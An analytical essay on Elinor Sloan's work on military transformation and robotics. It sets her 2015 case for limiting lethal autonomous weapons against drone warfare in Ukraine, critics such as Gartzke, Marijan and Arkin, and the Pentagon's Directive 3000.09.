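# Elinor Sloan on military robotics, autonomy and AI in strategy

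## Sloan's career and books on technology and war

Elinor Sloan is a professor of international relations at Carleton University in Ottawa. She writes on military technology and strategy and on defence policy, mostly that of Canada and the United States, but her research also covers the larger NATO allies, Australia, Russia and China. Robots are a small part of this work. Her main texts on them are an article, "Robotics at War" (2015), and a chapter that the US Army War College published in 2018. She wrote both after about fifteen years of writing on how armed forces adopt new technology.

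Sloan graduated from the Royal Military College of Canada, served as a logistics officer in the regular force and earned a doctorate at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University, according to a biography from CDFAI, a Canadian defence and foreign affairs institute. She then spent six years as an analyst in the Department of National Defence, where, according to Carleton University, she worked on US defence policy and advanced military technologies. NATO's air war over Kosovo took place during those years and supplied much of the evidence for her early work. She joined Carleton in 2002, the year her first book appeared.

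### The revolution in military affairs

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a major change in warfare that occurs when armed forces combine new technology with new doctrine and organisation. Military transformation is the deliberate reform of armed forces to exploit such a change. Since the 1990s, "RMA" has mostly referred to the change that information technology brought to war. In a review of Sloan's first book, the historian J. L. Granatstein (2002) traced interest in the RMA to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq proved no match for precision-guided weapons, satellite intelligence and sophisticated command and control.

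Sloan begins that book, *The Revolution in Military Affairs* (2002), by defining an RMA. As James Appathurai (2003) summarised the definition in *NATO Review*, advances in technology must lead to significant changes in how forces organise, train and equip for war, and so reshape the way they fight. By this definition, a more accurate bomb would not be a revolution if the air force using it planned and commanded as before. Sloan (2000) was also concerned with organisation in an earlier article, which described how NATO launched its Defence Capabilities Initiative in April 1999 to narrow the technology gap between the United States and its allies, then broadened it to cover doctrine and organisation, including forces that could deploy quickly and sustain themselves.

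In *Peacekeeping and the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2002), an article for the *Journal of Conflict Studies*, Sloan examined NATO's 78-day air campaign against Serbia during the 1999 Kosovo war. Cloud often covered the ground, and pilots struggled to hold a laser on a target long enough to guide a bomb to it. Small unmanned aircraft flew below the cloud, found Serbian troops in woods and bunkers, and sent pictures directly to combat aircraft circling overhead. Precision weapons had existed since the Vietnam War, but a more direct link between sensor and weapon now cut the time between seeing a target and attacking it. Data from NATO's radar aircraft, however, went through a command centre in Italy first and reached strike aircraft too late for them to hit moving vehicles.

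Sloan links two doctrines to this technology. "Precision force" is the idea that armed forces can strike faster, from further away and more accurately, doing much greater damage without killing large numbers of civilians. "Disengaged combat" is the idea that long-range strikes can achieve enough for ground troops to stay out of the fight until it is less dangerous for them.

Her own figures support only modest claims for both doctrines. Only about 35 per cent of the munitions that NATO launched over Kosovo were precision-guided. Assessors later confirmed the destruction of 93 of the 350 tanks and 153 of the 440 armoured personnel carriers that Serbia had in the province at the start. One report that Sloan cites counted only 50 tanks destroyed and 500 hits on decoys. The rules of engagement required pilots to see their targets, and in the first weeks cloud stopped almost half of the combat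 sorties from attacking. Pilots also stayed above 15,000 feet for their own safety, although flying at 10,000 feet would have been more tactically effective.

Some 80 per cent of Serbian armour losses came in the last two and a half weeks, after the Kosovo Liberation Army, the ethnic Albanian guerrilla force, had launched ground offensives that made Serbian units concentrate in the open. The air campaign intensified in the same period, so the ground offensives do not fully explain the losses. Still, the pattern suggests that the sensors and bombs were most effective once soldiers on the ground had forced the targets out of hiding. Sloan similarly concludes that precision force is a useful tool of first choice, which other measures may have to follow. She also separates the faults that engineers would probably fix, such as slow communications, from those they would not, such as the physical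 limits that prevent sensors from seeing inside a metal container.

### Drones and robots in the early work

In 2002, Sloan saw unmanned systems mainly as a way to keep people out of danger. Over Kosovo, drones collected information that crews would otherwise have had to gather by flying low, within reach of enemy fire. The campaign had shown that fighting from above the clouds was hard and that political leaders might hesitate to send pilots below them. Sloan reasoned that these two problems together were likely to push air forces towards unmanned combat aircraft.

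Sloan argued that countries usually undertake peace missions because their values have been offended, and seldom because their vital interests are threatened, so the public and its leaders will tolerate few deaths among their own troops. Yet the fighting can be as dangerous as in any war. She wrote that better technology can help compensate for the resulting dependence on operations with almost no casualties.

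The article's boldest proposal applies this to traditional peacekeeping, in which an outside force stands between two armies that have agreed to a ceasefire. Sloan imagined a no man's land populated by remote sensors and robotics, with long-range precision weapons to enforce it. Fewer peacekeepers would die, and the force would be more likely to stay until the parties reached a political settlement. An unmanned combat aircraft hovering overhead for days could add to the effect. Because it would carry both the sensor and the weapon, each side would have more reason to expect retribution for a violation.

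This was speculation based on a US Defense Science Board study of emerging technologies and the work of other RMA writers, and no such zone existed for Sloan to examine. She also says little about the issue that has since become the most contentious. She does not discuss whether a person would have to approve each strike inside the zone, or what would happen if a farmer or a refugee walked into it. The machines in her 2002 account watch, report and carry weapons, but she does not yet address their capacity to make decisions.

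Sloan also argued that effective peacekeeping depends on human contact, and that a patrol may need a network of local informants whatever technology it has. Men who carry out ethnic cleansing with small weapons can hide them in buildings and vehicles where no sensor will find them, and can go on killing unless a ground force of comparable strength confronts them. She nevertheless concluded that a country that prepares well for war will also be well prepared for peace. Her evidence supports this better for surveillance, which proved useful in every type of mission she considered, than for precision strike, which mattered mostly in the more violent ones.

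### How reviewers received the first book

Appathurai recommended *The Revolution in Military Affairs* to beginners and praised its clarity, though he suggested "RMA for Dummies" as a more suitable cover. His main criticism was that the book "neither discriminates nor provokes". He thought Sloan explained precision weapons, stealth, force projection and battlefield surveillance without judging which mattered most or separating the revolutionary from the merely modern. He pointed out that armies have needed long-distance transport since Hannibal, and he could not see why it was part of an RMA. The chapters on peace missions and on threats such as terrorism seemed unfocused to him.

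The complaint is fair for a survey meant to be comprehensive. It fits the *Journal of Conflict Studies* article less well, because there Sloan does rate the technologies by their usefulness. She finds surveillance and communications useful in all peace missions and stealth bombers useful in hardly any. Appathurai's own confidence also looks dated. In June 2003, soon after Baghdad fell, he called the invasion of Iraq the first major conflict to show what the RMA implied, and a vindication of those who had promoted transformation in the US military. The insurgency that followed showed that a quick victory over a conventional army could settle little.

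Granatstein focused on the book's message to Canada. Sloan compares the country with Australia, Britain, France and Germany, and finds that the Canadian Forces had talked about the RMA since 1998 but achieved very little because of falling budgets, slow procurement and shrinking numbers. She concludes that shrewd investment in the technologies "might be the only way to get increased efficiency" from such a small force. She treats technology as a substitute for people Canada lacked. Granatstein agreed that more money would be needed and doubted that the government would spend it.

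### From revolution to transformation

Sloan's second book, *Security and Defence in the Terrorist Era*, turned from technology to policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Granatstein's (2005) review, it argues that Canadian, North American and international security are too closely intertwined to discuss separately, and that Canada cannot keep its distance from the United States. Granatstein called the judgements balanced and the solutions "firm and fair". The second edition (2010) argues that Canada had assumed since the Second World War that threats would come from overseas, and should now pay equal attention to those at home. It also calls for as much attention to the effect of climate change on the Arctic as to terrorism and ballistic missile defence. The book discusses technology in terms of what the continent must defend against and with whom, and neither the review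 nor the publisher's summary mentions unmanned systems.

*Military Transformation and Modern Warfare* (2008) returned to the earlier subject and broadened it. Sloan now described transformation as three layers that overlap and sometimes compete. The first is the RMA, which conventional forces dominate. The second, which is newer, is irregular warfare, covering special operations, counterinsurgency, and postwar stabilisation and reconstruction. The third and widest includes homeland defence, space and nuclear policy. She used this scheme to compare countries, with two chapters on the United States, one each on China, Russia and NATO, and one on five American allies, including Canada.

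Sloan warned that Western countries, then fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, were concentrating on irregular warfare while China and Russia were working on the RMA and on the wider layer of space and nuclear forces. Sloan concluded that the United States and its allies should keep preparing for the full range of conflicts. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a conventional war between states, has made that advice look sound. The book also marks a change from 2002, when Sloan had called the contrast between high-technology war and low-technology peacekeeping artificial. If the layers can compete for money and training, spending on one may leave another short, and a force well prepared for war may not be ready for an insurgency. *Choice*, the American review journal for academic libraries, recommended the book as a review of the latest thinking on transformation. Unmanned systems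 are not listed separately in Praeger's summary or list of chapters.

### A textbook arranged by domain

*Modern Military Strategy* (first published in 2012) introduces students to what strategists have written since the Cold War. The second edition (2017) has nine chapters in three parts. The first part covers seapower, landpower, airpower, and nuclear power and deterrence. The second covers non-state actors, with a chapter on irregular war and a new one on peacekeeping and stabilisation. The third, "Technology and Strategy", covers joint theory (in which "joint" means that army, navy and air force operate together) and military transformation, cyberwar, and spacepower.

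Each chapter of *Modern Military Strategy* discusses recent thinkers alongside classical ones. The seapower chapter begins with Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval officer who held that command of the open ocean had decided the long contest between Britain and France. It contrasts him with Julian Corbett, the British historian who thought that navies could almost never decide a war alone, because people live on land. Sloan then reads two US Navy and Marine Corps documents of 1992 and 1994 as largely reflecting Corbett's vision. With the Soviet fleet gone, the United States could use its command of the sea to influence events ashore. In this account, strategy changed because a rival disappeared, and new technology had little to do with it, whereas the RMA literature treats technology as the cause of change and doctrine as the response.

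Robots may fly, sail or drive, so they have no single place in a book organised by domain. No chapter title names robotics or AI, even in the part on technology. Routledge's description of *Modern Military Strategy* gives as examples airpower in Libya and against the Islamic State group, and Stuxnet, the computer virus that attacked Iran's nuclear programme. It does not mention drones or autonomy. Sloan had already published "Robotics at War" by then, and that article is a far better guide to her thinking on robots than the textbook's outline.

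The book's ambitions may have narrowed. A notice from Carleton University (2015) said that it would end with trends and principles that might form the basis of a general theory of war. Routledge promises a conclusion on how classic and contemporary thinking relate within each domain. Andrew Krepinevich, whom Sloan had profiled in 2008 among the people behind military transformation, called the book insightful in an endorsement. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist who had expressed reservations about the scope and impact of the RMA since 1996, endorsed it in similar terms. *Military Strategy Magazine* has since reassessed Gray's doubts in light of drone warfare in Ukraine.

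As of August 2026, Carleton University listed two current research projects for Sloan: a book manuscript on domains of war and the Canadian Armed Forces, and a publicly funded study of how Canada and its close allies build their naval ships. Neither focuses on robotics or AI. The most recent of her selected publications is a 2025 article on shipbuilding in Australia, Britain and Canada, preceded by a 2021 article on communications satellites. "Robotics at War" is the only title on the list about robots, and none mentions AI.

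## Why Sloan expects armed forces to give machines more autonomy

Sloan's article "Robotics at War" appeared in autumn 2015 in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Her paper for a May 2015 conference on military robotics in Kingston, Ontario, became the opening chapter of *Robotics and Military Operations*, edited by Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal. The volume came out in 2018, but she cites nothing later than April 2015 in the chapter, so it belongs to the same stage of her thinking as the article.

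When Carleton University announced the article in October 2015, it quoted Sloan's sentence that advances in artificial intelligence had raised the prospect of lethal remote-controlled systems becoming more autonomous. Carleton presented this as her conclusion, but the same sentence appears on the first page of the chapter as her starting point, and she goes on to explain what is pushing armed forces in that direction.

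### From remote control to self-deciding machines

Sloan takes her definition of a robot from P. W. Singer, an American writer on military technology. He defines it as a machine with sensors, a processor that decides how to respond to what they detect, and tools that carry out the response. She thought the decision-making was the new element in 2015, and she places machines on a continuum according to how much of the decision people leave to them.

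Remote-controlled systems such as the Reaper, an armed drone, have the least autonomy. Semi-autonomous machines, which the Pentagon calls "self-directed", carry out preprogrammed actions without continuous human control. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, fits both descriptions. An operator thousands of miles away normally controls it, but it can also patrol an assigned area by itself. Sloan counts cruise missiles as semi-autonomous too, because they search for a target, evaluate it and attack it within limits that people set beforehand.

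A fully autonomous machine, which the Pentagon calls "self-deciding", would have no preprogrammed response and perhaps no preprogrammed goal. It would choose its own goal, learn from what it sensed and look for the best solution in situations nobody had foreseen. A weapon that picks its own targets within preset limits would not be fully autonomous.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from CSIS, a Washington research institute. This definition is less demanding than Sloan's, so a weapon the Pentagon calls autonomous may be only semi-autonomous in her terms. Many reports of "fully autonomous" drones in Ukraine use the Pentagon's meaning.

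Sloan thought technology might make full autonomy possible in the not-too-distant future. Simon Monckton, who wrote the next chapter of the same volume, was more sceptical. A robot has to sense its surroundings, build a model of them, plan and then act, and each step takes more computing as the terrain or mission becomes more complicated. He thought no system that was both useful and legal would be feasible for the foreseeable future.

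### Links that an enemy can jam

Armed forces first gave robots dull, repetitive or dangerous work, and remote control was enough for that. Sloan's first reason for expecting more autonomy is that the link to the operator is vulnerable. It needs satellites and a great deal of bandwidth, it can fail by accident, and an enemy can disrupt it with jamming or a cyberattack. The United States had invested heavily in protected communications, but a remotely controlled aircraft without a reliable link might still be unable to complete its mission.

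The war in Ukraine has shown how serious this weakness is. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer describes how his unit defeats Russian drones. Sometimes it drowns out the operator's signal. Sometimes it imitates the operator and sends false commands. For a time, one such command made drones disconnect from their controllers and fall. Other drones return to the last place where they had a stable signal when jamming starts, so the unit switches its jammer on and off, and the drone flies back and forth until it runs out of fuel.

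This last trick is relevant to an objection that Sloan reports. Some commanders want a constant link to every weapon and want robots to disengage if the link breaks. They fear that a machine acting by itself could compromise an operation, perhaps by revealing something they want to keep secret. In Ukraine, the enemy can easily stop a drone that disengages when it loses contact by cutting the link.

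Both armies have responded by having software on the drone do part of the operator's work. The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, is typical. As Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator locks the camera onto a target, and the software steers towards it even if jamming cuts the link. The software follows a moving, high-contrast shape and cannot tell a tank from a lorry. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. This finding relied on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers had an interest in reporting high success rates, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

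Adoption of AI guidance began slowly. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024, only 10,000 definitely used it, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In June 2026, Valle, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones into being in Ukraine"), still described pilots flying by hand while neural networks handled the final approach. He wrote that full autonomy might be technically possible, but that armed forces would hardly want it.

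Bondar reports that the Russian V2U drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, while those from October and November had no communication equipment. The drone has a laser altimeter for flying low over terrain without satellite navigation, and it uses a neural network to search for targets. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon. On Sloan's scale, however, the V2U is closer to a cruise missile, because its makers still determine what it targets.

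Ukraine may have done something similar earlier. A drone developer says that ten drones cut their links near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. Small Wars Journal noted in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially fields no such weapons.

Monckton wrote in 2015 that virtually all robots depended on satellite positioning to navigate. Russia's Geran drones, its version of the Iranian Shahed, can now steer by stored images of the terrain, as Murdoch reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026). In December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that jamming protected Kyiv from Shaheds that relied on satellite navigation or radio control, but that self-guided ones still struck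 the city, practically at random. UNITED24 Media quoted his post in *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

Armed forces have also responded to jamming in ways that Sloan did not consider. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio signal to jam, and its operator keeps full control. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), these make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight and reduces payload and endurance. Russia planned to fit 20-element antennas to protect satellite navigation from interference, according to Mukhina's *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (2026). Sloan was right that jamming would make radio control unreliable, but jamming makes autonomy necessary only where a cable or a better antenna will not work.

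### The people behind each drone

Sloan's second reason is that unmanned aircraft need many people. She cites US Air Force estimates of 168 for one Predator, 180 for one Reaper and 300 or more for one Global Hawk. According to Bunker's (2015) report on the Kingston conference, also titled *Robotics and Military Operations*, an Air Force drone commander warned there that flying drones around the world took more people than flying manned aircraft. Machines that do not need continuous control ought to need fewer people. Some US Army leaders believed that convoys of semi-autonomous supply vehicles could cut a brigade from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000.

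These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Sloan does not break the totals down by job, and an aircraft that flies itself still needs mechanics and image analysts. The brigade estimate depends on vehicles that can drive themselves in war, and Sloan points out that ground robots did worse than people on snow-covered roads, in dust storms and when driving into the sun. Ten years later, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to apply autonomous navigation to ground vehicles.

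Ground robots have nevertheless taken soldiers out of some assaults. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and small drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely, so the attack reduced the danger to soldiers but did not show that fewer soldiers were needed. *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, from The Decoder, describes another successful attack without infantry.

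Autonomy has reduced the skill that each operator needs. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, and that one or two such drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. But autonomy has not led to the smaller force that Sloan's sources predicted. As drones have become cheaper and easier to use, armies have flown more of them. Russia expects to need 1 million drone specialists by 2030 for civilian and military work, according to its national planning, and it established a separate military branch for unmanned systems in 2025.

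### Speed and the human in the loop

Speed is the third reason. Sloan explains it through the OODA loop, a commander's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster gets "inside" the enemy's loop, meaning the situation has already changed by the time the enemy acts.

Suppose twenty drones will reach a ship in one minute. The radar detects them and software works out their courses almost at once, and the guns can fire within a second of an order. If an officer takes ten seconds to study each drone and approve a shot, the ship can fire at no more than six of them. Faster radar or guns would make almost no difference, because the officer's approval is the slowest step.

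That officer is in the loop. As machines become semi-autonomous, Sloan expects people to move onto the loop, where one person assigns tasks to several machines and monitors them. Command becomes more like supervising subordinates than operating equipment. She adds that the robots would still need human permission for a lethal strike. This is hard to reconcile with her classification of cruise missiles, and it doesn't solve the ship's problem. The navy could go further and let the guns fire unless the officer intervened. The ship could then engage all twenty drones, but the officer would have an average of three seconds per drone to notice a mistake.

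Sloan warns that war may become too fast for remote operators, and that a force without fully autonomous systems may be unable to compete with one that has them. Here she uses "fully autonomous" more loosely than she defines it. The ship needs guns that can fire without waiting for approval, but it doesn't need ones that choose their own goals. Her argument about speed therefore supports weapons that decide quickly within preset limits, which are semi-autonomous on her scale.

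Her argument has held up best in air defence. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine operational realities from Ukraine's frontline* argues that in a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. It adds that full autonomy remains rare and most systems keep an operator in or on the loop.

Attackers are also getting faster. In one week of November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds and neutralised 91 per cent of its other drones, according to General Staff figures in Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. The two percentages may not be comparable, since jamming can neutralise a drone without shooting it down. They also don't prove that human decisions caused the difference. Faster drones leave less time to decide, but they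 can also outrun an interceptor launched promptly.

### Swarms and the return of mass

Sloan thought armed forces needed new doctrine as well as better machines. Early in the Second World War, Britain and France used tanks without fundamentally changing how they fought, while Germany combined tanks with aircraft in the *Blitzkrieg*, a more powerful form of warfare. Technology's dependence on doctrine had been central to her account of the RMA, and she now applied the idea to robots. Until 2015, drones had mostly taken over tasks from manned aircraft, in skies where no enemy could threaten them. No remotely controlled aircraft had yet fought another, and she thought armed forces had the most doctrinal work to do on this kind of combat.

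Combat between drones is now routine. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces how Ukraine developed interceptor drones as Russia stepped up its attacks with conventional and jet-powered drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), lists drone operators among the defenders, alongside fighter aircraft, missile units and electronic warfare. Fewer than 200 of the targets were missiles, and Ukrainian forces also neutralised more than 43,000 smaller battlefield drones that month.

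Russia's experience supports Sloan's point about organisation, because better coordination and training made its existing machines more dangerous. In August 2024 Russia set up Rubicon, a centre that fights and trains other units. Bondar reports that Ukrainian soldiers then noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics, with drones targeting the antennas, satellite terminals and supply lines that Ukrainian drone crews depended on.

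Sloan describes two possible doctrines. In the "mothership" concept, a few valuable robots seek out an objective, achieve it and return to a central command post. In "swarming", many cheap robots operate independently towards a common goal, and when one locks onto a target it signals the others to converge on it. Battlefields had been emptying for two centuries, from the mass armies of the Napoleonic wars to the small, mobile units of the information age, and Sloan thought swarming would reverse this trend. Following the American defence analysts Robert Work and Shawn Brimley, she expected quantity to become critical again.

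Armed forces are again using weapons in large numbers. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated model. Early Molniyas cost around $300 each, and a Lancet costs about $50,000. Large, reusable drones have fared worse. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down Russia's Orion, a long-range drone with no meaningful way to protect itself.

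Swarming has developed much less. In 2025, CSIS found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine and no swarms in which drones communicated, decided and adapted together. The V2U comes closest, flying in groups of six or seven that scatter when one is lost and then regroup. Bondar infers that the drones may recognise one another by markings on their wings. Doing so would avoid a weakness of the swarm Sloan describes, whose signals an enemy could jam. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. This was months before Ukraine recovered versions without modems, so the behaviour alone does not rule out a human operator.

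Mass has mostly come from very large numbers of drones, each flown by a person. Machines are filling the battlefield, but it has continued to empty of people, so the reversal Sloan predicted is only half complete. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he had seen no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered, "only drones".

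## Where Sloan would limit lethal machines, and who disagrees

In the volume edited by Braun and colleagues, Sloan advises the United States and its allies on which machines to build, based on whether a robot can kill and how much it decides for itself.

| | Remote-controlled | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlethal | Pursue | Pursue | Pursue |
| Lethal | Pursue in every domain, with a person making each decision to fire | Use only in closely prescribed situations where the machine is likely to meet only other machines | Same limit as for semi-autonomous machines |

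Sloan favours nonlethal robots partly because they do some jobs better than people. A fleet of drones could watch territorial waters continuously, whereas patrol aircraft pass only now and then. Robots could also give a government a way to respond to a crisis that does not threaten its vital interests, for example by sending drones to help aid agencies track refugees. In 2002 she imagined precision weapons enforcing a ceasefire line, but the robots she now proposes for peace missions are nonlethal.

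A machine can move from one row of the table to the other more easily than it might seem. Sloan acknowledges that many machines can carry both lethal and nonlethal tools, and that the difference may be which tools a mission uses. The Predator drone flew surveillance missions over the Balkans in the mid-1990s, received missiles in early 2001 and was in combat over Afghanistan that autumn. An air force could follow Sloan's advice and buy a semi-autonomous surveillance drone, then add a missile and turn it into a weapon she would restrict.

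Sloan's model for lethal machines that act without a human controller is a defensive missile that destroys an incoming one. She expects such encounters more often at sea and in the air than on land. But a missile that hits a crewed aircraft also kills the pilot, so the limit depends on whether anyone is aboard the target, and confining such weapons to sea and air doesn't ensure that no one is. On land, Sloan worries that as robots become more lifelike, a robot might mistake a person for another robot. The ground robots in Ukraine are vehicles that don't look like people, so the greater danger there is that soldiers and civilians move among them.

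### Law, judgement and an ethical doubt

Sloan's main reasons for limiting lethal machines come from two duties in the law of armed conflict. Discrimination requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Proportionality prohibits an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Writing in 2015, she thought that lethal machines without a human controller could meet neither duty, and that AI capable of meeting them might never exist.

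Better sensors and software should help with discrimination, but an accurate image may not be enough. A man digging beside a road at night could be laying a mine or clearing a ditch, and a surrendering soldier wears the same uniform as one who is fighting.

Proportionality requires a judgement about value. Suppose software predicts that destroying a bridge will kill ten civilians. The bridge matters much more if an armoured column is about to cross it than on a quiet day. A machine could estimate the deaths, but no sensor can measure how many would be excessive relative to the benefit of delaying the column. Sloan calls this a judgement call and doubts that machines will manage it, because so much depends on context.

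For the same reason, she considers lethal semi-autonomous and autonomous robots unsuited to irregular war and special operations. Insurgents often live among civilians and dress like them, so a force needs to know the place and its people before it can tell who is fighting. Sloan would have humans do this work, with help from any kind of nonlethal robot and from remote-controlled lethal ones.

Sloan also writes that it is unclear whether a robot could ever ethically kill a human, however clever it becomes. She does not argue the point further, though it is the only one of her reasons that would still hold if machines learned to apply the law well.

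Sloan also lists moral advantages. Robots will not rape, panic or take revenge on civilians, and they have no instinct for self-preservation that might make them shoot too soon. She expects lethal robots to be precise and, unlike nuclear weapons, to cause limited collateral damage. She also expects them to avoid the unnecessary suffering that led to bans on chemical and biological weapons. But a precise weapon can still hit the wrong person, so precision alone does not satisfy the duty of discrimination. The editors of the volume add that confidence in limited damage may make leaders more willing to use lethal force.

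### Whether distance makes killing too easy

Sloan would allow remote-controlled weapons everywhere. She considers the worry that political leaders might authorise force more readily when they put no pilots at risk, and replies that, according to anecdotal evidence, "warfare by committee" produces fewer strikes. Lawyers and officials watch the video and veto attacks they consider illegal, and the operators are far from the rush of combat.

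The American political scientist Erik Gartzke reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Blood and robots* (2019). He explained that countries usually prefer a bargain to a war because war brings heavy losses, and that they fight when they disagree about who would prevail or who cares more. If two countries claim the same island, one that fights knowing that thousands of its soldiers would die shows how much it wants the island. If it risks only drones, it shows much less resolve, and its rival has little reason to concede.

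Gartzke therefore expects automation to make conflicts more frequent and less decisive. He also expects it to weaken inhibitions against attacking civilians, because an enemy that cannot hurt soldiers will look for other people to attack. He predicts that automation will do most to revive ground forces, whereas Sloan thinks autonomous weapons are more likely in the air and at sea. Gartzke's argument is theoretical. He illustrates it with cases such as American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen, but does not measure whether drones have caused more wars.

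Sloan and Gartzke could both be right, because Sloan's anecdotes concern only individual strikes, not the decision to start a campaign. A lawyer may stop a particular strike in a campaign that the government would never have started if it had needed to risk pilots.

Even her reassurance about individual strikes depends on the committee having time to think. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher interviewed by Puddister (2025) in *Project Ploughshares researcher calls for ‘meaningful human control’ over AI-enabled warfare*, described how Israel used AI to recommend targets in Gaza. She said that people spent about 20 seconds reviewing each recommendation, and that the military went from 50–100 targets a year to that many in a day. Marijan acknowledged that all of this came from journalists' investigations, because Israel had not explained how it used the systems. The intensity of the war must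 account for part of the increase, but having a person approve the targets did not keep the number of strikes low.

### The case for a ban and the case for ethical machines

Marijan works for Project Ploughshares, the peace research institute of the Canadian Council of Churches. The institute has links with Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition. The coalition wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and regulate all others. Marijan calls for a legally binding agreement, followed by more detailed ones.

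Her central idea is "meaningful human control", which requires that the people who use a weapon understand how it works, have accurate information and be able to intervene in time, and that someone be accountable for what it does. She argues that if a commander could not have foreseen a machine's behaviour, it would be hard to hold the commander responsible. She also believes that human life is sacred and that people should not become "a set of zeros and ones". This belief gives a reason for the ethical doubt that Sloan leaves unexplained.

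Sloan's limit and such a treaty would restrict many of the same weapons, but the treaty would bind governments more firmly. Sloan advises leaders, who can change their minds, and she expects attitudes to autonomous weapons to change with the ethical environment. Supporters of a treaty want to take that choice away before a war tempts leaders to abandon the limit. They also want stricter human control. Sloan accepts a lethal robot if a human is directly in the loop, but someone who approves a recommendation after 20 seconds may not meet Marijan's standard.

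A treaty would be difficult to enforce. Marijan concedes that states constantly violate humanitarian law, but argues that weaker countries would be worse off without rules to appeal to. She thinks the United States resists the word "control" because it fears losing to a rival, such as China, that accepts fewer restraints.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, defends nearly the opposite position. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, even without being perfect. A robot can wait to confirm a target before firing because it need not protect itself, and anger or fear will not distort its judgement. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them.

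Sloan grants Arkin most of these advantages, but they disagree about what would follow if a machine passed the test. Suppose trials showed that a robot killed half as many civilians as soldiers did on the same missions. Arkin would have a strong reason to use it, because more civilians would die if it weren't used. Sloan would still ask whether a machine should be allowed to kill a person at all.

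Arkin's governor also depends on the judgements that Sloan doubts machines can make. If the sensors label a farmer as a fighter, the governor will approve the attack, and a person must still assign a value to a target such as a bridge. Marijan says that civilian deaths rose in Gaza although supporters of military AI had promised they would fall. Her example counts against that promise but does not test Arkin's proposal, because the systems she describes recommended targets to people.

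### Whether the limit can survive competition

Sloan warns that a force without full autonomy may be unable to compete with one that has it. This is a serious problem for her limit, because a government that follows her advice could lose. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some American defence leaders have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

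Sloan's limit allows ships' guns and missiles that fire at incoming drones, the weapons that the need for speed most clearly supports. But it would rule out using a drone such as the Russian Molniya against a vehicle with a driver, because the Molniya finishes its attack alone if it loses its link, which makes it semi-autonomous on her scale. An army that followed the limit would give up one of the most useful answers to jamming, even though a person had chosen the target.

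A limit based on who chooses the target would be easier to keep. It would allow the Molniya's final approach but still rule out a drone such as the Russian V2U, which searches for its own targets. American policy has included a similar limit since 2012, but Sloan's account of that policy is unreliable.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Sloan writes that it allows human-supervised autonomous weapons to attack targets other than people, and that it does not address fully autonomous systems. She takes "human-supervised autonomous" to mean semi-autonomous.

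The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contradicts her. It counts a human-supervised weapon as autonomous if the weapon can select and engage targets by itself, even though a human can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected. An unmanned semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications link must not choose new targets.

Sloan's quotation also leaves out an important restriction. The permission for supervised weapons covered only the local defence of crewed bases, ships, aircraft and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Three senior officials had to approve any other lethal autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. In an emergency, the deputy defense secretary could waive most of the requirements, but not the legal review.

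A machine that chooses its own goals, which is what Sloan means by full autonomy, could also select and attack targets without a human, so it would still need the officials' approval. This weakens one possible defense of Sloan, that the directive does not discuss such machines. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Mark Gubrud, who supported a ban, wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that the directive looked like a "stony rejection" of one.

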